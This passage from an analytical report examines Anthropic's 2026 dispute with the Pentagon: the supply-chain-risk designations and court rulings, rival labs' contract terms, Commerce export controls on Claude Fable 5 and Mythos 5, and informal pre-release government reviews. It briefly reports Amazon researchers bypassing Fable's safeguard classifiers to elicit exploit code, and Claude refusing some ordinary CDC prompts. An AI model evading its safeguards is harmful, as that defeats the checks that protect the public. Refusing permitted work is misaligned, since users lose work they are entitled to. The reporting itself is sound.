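| Conduct | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies use |
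| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find in writing that none is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress | The agency head must find in writing that none is reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance, though the Constitution may | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

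Both laws allow the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from covered work, including as a subcontractor, but not to forbid contractors from dealing with that supplier in their other business. Anthropic challenged the penalties on 9 March, in San Francisco under the older law and in Washington under the newer one.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the penalties challenged in her court. Her order restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still lawfully switch suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order, and the appeal is on hold.

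On 8 April, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did agree to hear the case quickly. So for the time being, contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep buying it.

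On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The most important was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected what it said, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government argued that a negotiating position is not speech. Lin held that Amodei had been taking part in a public debate about how far the government should use AI, and that his speech was still protected even though he made it during contract talks.

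She relied mainly on the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in the post that announced the designation. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, and the department acted only once the company rejected the contract term. Lin was unpersuaded because the restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The government also took the continued talks in Michael's "very close" email as proof that it was not punishing speech. Lin thought the email showed that officials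 were pursuing a deal in private while making an example of Anthropic in public.

The officials' statements are strong evidence because the officials wrote them at the time and attached them to the penalties. The timing is weaker evidence. Amodei refused the terms and publicly explained why in the same statement on 26 February, so the next day's penalties could have been a response to either the refusal or the public explanation. The threat of 24 February also followed weeks of both press coverage and failed negotiation.

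Lin also found that the government should have warned Anthropic and heard its answer before acting. With that chance, Anthropic could easily have corrected the belief that it had a way into the department's systems, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

The designation did not meet the requirements of § 3252. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She found no sign that the department had considered less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract. The department's own regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time, had provided it instead. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

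Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for some agencies on particular claims because they had taken no action or only interim steps. She also repeated that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

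The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The result depended largely on the word "manipulate". The 2018 Act covers, among other risks, the risk that someone will "manipulate" how a product is built or run and so "deny" the government its use. Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. He did not doubt that Anthropic shaped Claude with "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the opinion at length. On this reading, a developer that trains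 a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it, even if everyone knows about the training.

The majority pointed out that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. In the California case, the government had repeatedly cited one example from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had given that incident little weight because Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and nobody suggested malice. Under Katsas's reading, a refusal matters with or without malice, because the tool did not do what the user needed.

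Anthropic's evidence that it has no remote "kill switch" also carried less weight, because Katsas reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. This is the strongest part of the government's case, because a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment could lead to deaths, even if its developer acted in good faith and told the customer everything it knew.

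The majority also deferred to the government on procedure. It held that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before making "a clean break". It found that any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless because the department sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the reply and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision.

The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety as free speech. But it found that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI.

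The two courts disagree less about what the statutes mean than the results suggest. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower § 3252. They disagree much more about motive, because Hegseth signed both designations on the same day and Michael's memo supplied much of the reasoning for each. This is partly because they counted different things as speech. The majority asked whether officials had punished Anthropic for favouring regulation, which is easy to reject because Anthropic had favoured it for years. Lin asked whether they had punished it for publicly explaining why it refused. Her question fits the evidence better, because Hegseth and Michael often complained about the company's public statements. The department might still have excluded a quieter company that rejected the same term.

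### The dissent and the rehearing petition

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would not include an "honest and upfront" restriction in a contract. She added that the company that took Anthropic's place would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

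Her warning matters for the argument about who should decide. Anthropic's defenders say that a government can always buy elsewhere, and the government's defenders say that a company can always decline. If a secretary can penalize an open refusal, companies are much less free to decline, and competition between suppliers protects them less. The majority would probably answer that exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain is a limited consequence, and that a company unwilling to meet the Pentagon's terms would not have kept the work anyway. But a company that refuses terms ordinarily loses its own contract, while a designation also prevents other contractors from using its product in their Pentagon work.

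In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative history pointed to a narrower set of threats. Judges disagree about how much weight legislative history deserves.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes its four arguments. Anthropic contends that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that a single sentence about urgency cannot excuse the lack of notice. It also argues that the court has given more procedural protection to alleged foreign terrorist organisations than to Anthropic, and that the judges overlooked the department's own words about the company's "ideology".

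A recent decision supports the argument about notice. On 18 August the same court ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. As Lin described that ruling, the judges required the Pentagon to give notice and a chance to respond before applying such a label, and would not presume that hearing from the company earlier would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case called a similar failure harmless. The remedy in the Hesai case is less encouraging for Anthropic, because the judges sent the label back to the Pentagon without cancelling it. A victory on notice alone might therefore leave Anthropic excluded while the Pentagon repeated the process.

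By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, especially as courts grant few rehearing requests. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 Act stands.

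### What the courts protected

No judge in either court questioned the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude. Lin set aside the penalties that reached furthest beyond the contract, which were the order to every federal agency and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit left Anthropic barred from the Pentagon's supply chain, both directly and through other contractors. So far, the courts have blocked the most destructive part of what Hegseth threatened but not the rest. In the earlier model's terms, they have reduced L, the loss from a wider penalty, much more reliably than q, the chance that some penalty sticks.

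Those two results leave in dispute whether a government may treat a refusal as a security risk when the company has hidden nothing. Lin's answer depended partly on social media posts in which officials announced their anger. A future secretary could cite the 2018 Act and mention only the rejected contract term, not the company's views. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the company would then find it much harder to prove retaliation, even if the motive were the same.

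## How rival developers answered the same demand

Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that the Pentagon made the same demand of OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three accepted it. In July 2025, the department's AI office had given each of them an agreement like Anthropic's, according to CDAO (2025).

### Who signed, and when

The three rivals first accepted the term for unclassified work. By 11 February 2026, OpenAI had joined Google and xAI in agreeing to lawful-use terms for GenAI.mil. Google and xAI also removed some restrictions built into their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT the public uses, with its standard guardrails, although Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks* reported that the company eased several restrictions on users.

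More is at stake on classified networks, where the military plans missions and chooses targets. Until late February, Claude was the only model on the most sensitive ones. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the first agreement with a rival, and other agreements followed.

| Signed or reported (2026) | Supplier | Permission for classified use |
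|---|---|---|
| 23 February | xAI | "All lawful use" |
| 27 February | OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", with conditions |
| 27 April | Google | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| 1 May | Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI | "Lawful operational use" |

The May list comes from *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the War Department, the administration's name for the Defense Department. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven. The choice of models was narrower than the list suggests. As Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth, Reflection had not yet publicly released a model. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the computing systems on which other companies' models run.

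Outsiders know little about most of these terms. Warren complained in July that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the lawful-use standard. Most of what outsiders know about Google's terms comes from leaks. OpenAI published part of its contract, so its claims are easier to check.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two match Anthropic's exceptions. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said on the day of Anthropic's deadline that he shared its limits.

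The contract is less absolute than the list, because it permits "all lawful purposes" and defines most of the limits by reference to existing law and policy. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official, said in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* that the department's contracts generally cite existing legal authorities and include safety mechanisms that both sides have agreed to.

The model may not independently direct weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, this clause prohibits nothing. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. Warren adds that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The limit on automated decisions likewise covers only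 decisions for which the rules already require a person's approval.

The original surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", which left room for constrained monitoring and for arguing that records anyone can buy are not private. Amodei worried mainly that agencies would combine such records.

After critics attacked the deal, which Altman called "definitely rushed", OpenAI and the department added language to it on 2 March. The addition bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which both sides understand to include deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

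The table compares these terms with what Anthropic had asked for and with reports of Google's contract.

| | Anthropic's request | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Not intended for mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
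| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | Not intended for autonomous weapons, with the same qualification |
| Automated decisions | No exception sought | None where the rules require human approval | Not reported |
| Technical control | None once the department has installed Claude | OpenAI runs its own safety systems | Google adjusts its settings at the government's request |

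Critics argue that lawful-use terms make a company's own limits meaningless. Warren wrote that any such standard "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. This criticism is largely right about OpenAI's weapons clause, which is weaker than the exception Anthropic wanted, but it is less convincing about surveillance after the March amendment. Agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data, so the amendment's ban on using it to track people goes further than the law. As written, the ban is also broader than Anthropic's exception in one respect, because it covers surveillance in general, not only mass surveillance.

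The amendment still has gaps. It opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and it covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. The department could search a large dataset for foreign targets and surveil Americans in the process, which is why Warren asked whether the contracts allow "incidental" surveillance.

OpenAI's claim that the contract would hold even if the law changed is also hard to confirm. The company says the agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", but in the published extract only Directive 3000.09 has a date. The clause on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without specifying a version. The contract may specify one elsewhere, but from the extract alone, a future secretary could argue that a looser policy also loosens the limit.

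Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any supplier narrower terms than it offered Anthropic in February. OpenAI says it asked the government to offer its terms to every developer and does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. If the Pentagon refused Anthropic a ban on surveillance with purchased data and gave OpenAI one days later, that limit itself cannot have been the main obstacle. If it offered Anthropic the same wording, Anthropic's refusal looks harder to justify on surveillance, though not on weapons.

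### Safeguards and breach

OpenAI argued that its technical safeguards would protect its red lines better than a contract alone. It kept control of its "safety stack", the systems around the model, including classifiers that detect prohibited uses. It would supply the model only through the cloud, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI had some grounds for saying that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one, because Anthropic had relied on its contract alone.

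Each safeguard has limits. OpenAI says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the cloud-only rule prevents. A drone that has lost its connection would need one, but a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server. A classifier may also fail to tell permitted work from prohibited work, because a request to match two lists of names can look the same in a foreign investigation as in a domestic one.

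OpenAI presents its staff's involvement as a check on misuse, but its engineers also help the military use the system, and these two roles could conflict. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract amendment dated 27 February, which the publication obtained through a lawsuit. The amendment places OpenAI engineers inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". An engineer whose job is to make the system useful to a military command may be reluctant to report that command. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The documents released so far on Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for their classified agreements.

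OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, as it could with any other contract. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, considers this OpenAI's only way to force the government to comply. Anthropic had assumed it was also free to walk away, but the government designated it a supply-chain risk. A company that has watched this happen may hesitate to end its own contract.

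Duffy's argument somewhat understates OpenAI's position, because the company could also block a prohibited request without ending the contract. In his risk memo, Michael treated this kind of control as a danger in Anthropic's case, days after the department had signed with OpenAI, which openly runs and updates its own safety systems. This weakens the technical case against Anthropic, though the department could reply that it trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the government's right to decide which lawful uses to pursue.

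The department also seems to have wanted a more compliant model from OpenAI. A contract version released to The Intercept called for "minimal refusal rates", and both sides signed a separate document on 6 February that appears to accept that version. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the clause came from an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected it and that the final contract does not contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Biddle had requested only final documents, and none of those released was marked as a draft. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause, and if OpenAI did reject it, the company still got the larger deal.

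### Google's terms and the employee letters

Google agreed to give the government more technical control than OpenAI did. It will adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google has no veto over how the government uses its models. Google therefore has no obvious way to enforce the wording on surveillance and weapons, which only states what the two sides intend.

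On 27 April more than 560 Google employees published an open letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse this kind of classified military work. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that news of the deal broke hours later. The letter soon had more than 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents.

Google went ahead with its Pentagon contract despite a protest by employees. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, defended the contract. Google said it was "proud" to be part of a broad group of suppliers supporting national security (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, Washington Examiner, 2026). In 2018, a staff revolt had led Google to give up a Pentagon contract. This time, the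 employees' letter came out on the day Google amended its contract, so it was probably too late to change the terms. Two rivals had also already signed, so a refusal by Google would no longer have kept AI models like its own off classified networks.

In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported. The withdrawal kept Google's engineers off that project but did not restrict how the military could use Gemini, Google's model, under the later agreement.

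Before Anthropic's February deadline, employees at OpenAI and Google had called on their executives to stand with Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). Altman told staff in a memo that he wanted to do "the right thing, not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous", and conceded that it might not "look good" at first. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI held an all-staff meeting on 27 February and announced its deal hours later. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's two limits as its own red lines and publicly opposed the designation, but it did not hold out for the same contract terms.

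### Did they sign out of fear?

The penalties against Anthropic cannot explain the agreements for unclassified work, because all three rivals had accepted lawful-use terms at least two weeks before the penalties. The rivals were probably responding to the department's general policy. Hegseth's January memo had made such terms a condition of new AI contracts, so a company could have accepted them just to avoid losing the sale, without fearing further penalties.

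xAI's classified deal also came before the penalties, though after the threats. By then a senior official had told Axios that the department would make sure Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this", a remark that Duffy quotes. But xAI had already accepted the same standard for GenAI.mil, so fear is not needed to explain why it accepted it again. The company did not respond to Axios' questions about the deal.

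OpenAI is the hardest case to interpret. On 23 February sources described it as "not close" to a classified agreement, and one was unsure that it would accept the lawful-use standard for that work. It signed four days later, after Hegseth had given Anthropic his ultimatum, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. It also knew that the Pentagon might soon need a replacement for Anthropic, and the department had already contacted it with "a new sense of urgency". OpenAI therefore had a chance to win business on better terms than it could have got a month earlier.

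OpenAI says it wanted to give the military strong models and to "de-escalate" the conflict between the department and American AI developers. It thereby acknowledges that the dispute influenced its decision, but not that it feared for itself. Its behaviour doesn't suggest much fear either. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and it obtained a tighter surveillance clause three days after the penalties. However, criticising the designation was safer once OpenAI had signed.

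Google's decision is easier to explain without fear, even though it signed two months after the penalties. The New York Times had reported in February that Google was "close" to a classified deal, although a defense official disputed that it was ahead of OpenAI. Google had also loosened its models' restrictions for the unclassified platform, so agreeing to adjust its safety settings continued an existing practice. It withdrew from the drone contest, and the Pentagon still signed with it in April. But withdrawing from a contest is a milder refusal than insisting on conditions for a product the military already uses, so this is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would have responded if Google had insisted on such conditions.

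The timing fits either explanation for Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. The largest of them have far more government business to lose than a specialist AI developer, so any threat of a wider penalty would be more serious for them. That business also gives them an ordinary commercial reason to keep the government happy.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic itself, told a court that blacklisting an American company created uncertainty throughout the industry and had "a chilling effect on U.S. innovation", according to McDowell News' *Pentagon, tech industry at odds*. The brief is evidence of concern among suppliers, but it was written to support Anthropic's case and does not show that any member accepted a contract term because of the blacklisting. Judge Henderson's later warning about Anthropic's replacement concerns the choices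 that suppliers face from now on.

Retaliation may therefore have hurried OpenAI and discouraged later signatories from asking for more. The evidence for competition and ordinary customer pressure is stronger, because they can explain the agreements made before anyone was punished.

### What a replacement does for the government

As long as Claude was the only model on the most sensitive networks, the Pentagon could not exclude Anthropic without hurting itself. Officials admitted to Axios in February that replacing Claude would be very difficult. In late March, insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) thought rivals might need months to become nearly as useful in war.

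xAI's agreement improved the government's position before Grok had replaced anything. It showed that at least one developer would accept the terms, so Anthropic could no longer expect the Pentagon to run out of suppliers. Officials hoped to use the deals with xAI and Google to put pressure on Anthropic, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used*. Warren cited a similar report about the May agreements. In the earlier two-company game, a rival's acceptance makes refusing more expensive for the company. Here it also made a penalty cheaper for the government.

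The six-month phase-out made it even easier for the government to penalize Anthropic, because the military didn't need a working substitute first. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

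The move slightly overran the department's 180-day deadline, which expired at the start of September. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs, had moved months earlier. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

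Both men had reasons to call the change a success, since Michael had led the negotiations and Sankar's company depends on the Pentagon. Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster, but he offered no test results. Such comparisons can also miss problems caused by switching. According to Scientific American, experienced users learn where a model tends to fail, then have to learn again when a new one makes different mistakes. At first, they may check for Claude's errors and overlook the replacement's.

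The department would have reason to use several suppliers even without the dispute. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of which company made the model, because the leading model keeps changing and the military could have been left with one that had fallen behind (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This is a sound reason to sign with Google or xAI, but a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic, since removing a leading developer leaves the department with less choice.

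Having several suppliers also weakens the argument for imposing identical terms on all of them. The Pentagon's fear that a private company could veto its missions depended on there being no alternative supplier. If a commander can switch models, a restriction on one is an inconvenience. The department could then accept different limits from different developers and use each model where its terms allow. It would still face a problem if every good model had the same restriction, or if switching took too long during an operation.

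A replacement model also helps the government only while it can do the same work. The Pentagon had found other models for the work Claude was doing in February, but within weeks Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, with advanced cyber abilities. Other government agencies began testing it in April and May alongside rival cyber models. The White House had at one point considered an order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely, but Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) concluded that the government "couldn't ice Anthropic out for long".

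## When governments press for tighter limits

In June 2026, less than four months after the Pentagon announced Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's limits on Claude, whereas Commerce feared that the limits were too easy to get around. The two demands are compatible, because a government may want a powerful tool without restrictions for itself and with tight ones for everybody else, but they put opposite pressures on the same developer.

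### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

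Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

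Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that covers exports at risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

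The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called this letter's breadth unprecedented. The letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, and treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions since 2009, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

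The government based its case on how the models could be misused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that other departments had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

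Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed nothing special, because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the Amazon technique gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. An official might still have worried about the next technique, since the full abilities of Mythos lay behind Fable's safeguards and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a way to unlock them broadly. That fear is reasonable, but it applies to any strong model with imperfect safeguards. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

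The two sides and Amazon then spent two weeks reviewing the report. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The less restricted model therefore came back first, which makes sense if the main concern is who uses it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos.

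Fable came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide technical staff to work alongside the testers, report serious bypasses quickly, and supply computing power for government research. Some of these commitments extended cooperation that had already lasted nearly two years. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a bypass is. The rating is based on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

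Several things help explain why Anthropic cooperated quickly here after refusing the Pentagon despite severe consequences. This time it faced a binding order, and the penalty was already in force, so it had no reason to doubt that the penalty would hold. Conceding also did less damage, because a stricter classifier annoys programmers but does not offend staff who joined the company because of its caution. And Anthropic already believed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute set clear and fair procedures. It objected more to how Commerce had acted than to the power itself.

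Some observers suspected retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and saw the order as another attempt to hurt a company officials disliked. The order's thin technical basis and its focus on a single company fit that reading, but later events fit it less well. Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days, the published terms of Anthropic's return did not change its limits on military use, and the government had by then put similar pressure on Anthropic's main rival.

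### GPT-5.6 and the "voluntary" framework

On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that its next model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, The Information reported. The request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American developer to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

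OpenAI agreed and shared the partners' names with the government. It presented the limited launch as a short-term step and the best route to wider availability within weeks. It also stated its reservations publicly, writing that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models overnight, so it had good reason to prefer a delay it could plan for.

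The request came before the review process was fully in place. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models", which are identified through classified benchmarking. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. The public usually gets a model after the trusted partners do, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days. The order expressly rules out turning the review into a mandatory licence.

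Critics from different political camps concluded that the order had created a licensing system anyway. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created involuntary preapproval in practice, and took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the treatment of GPT-5.6 showed that Anthropic was the first instance of a general policy rather than a special case. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objected that officials had reportedly finalised the framework in early August without publishing it.

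The critics' best evidence is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A company that skips the review breaks no law, but it risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, was examining unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them.

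The government says that developers share models by choice, that officials assess the risks themselves, and that the rules are still developing. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases, though he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". This approach has some merit. Congress had passed no licensing law, models with new offensive abilities were arriving every few months, and a published threshold might reveal to an adversary what the government worries about. A private request can also be narrower and faster than a statute.

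The arrangement lacks most of the protections a company has under an ordinary licensing system, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped it. An informal system is harder to challenge, because a developer that agrees to a request has no order to take to court. The James Madison Institute adds that an administration standing between a developer and its revenue can extract other concessions. These need not be about safety, since an official could also hold up a release to get looser terms for military use.

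### The request to pause cryptography research

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, and they told the government. VandeHei reports that the labs believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so. The findings alarmed the National Security Agency, and the administration asked the labs to pause the work.

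Officials feared that China might steal the results. This is a strong argument for a pause, because the danger of such a finding depends on who learns of it before banks, hospitals and governments have replaced the vulnerable encryption. The labs are also responsible for their own security. The argument against a pause is that the weaknesses already exist. If American researchers stop looking, foreign ones may find them first, and defenders will have no warning.

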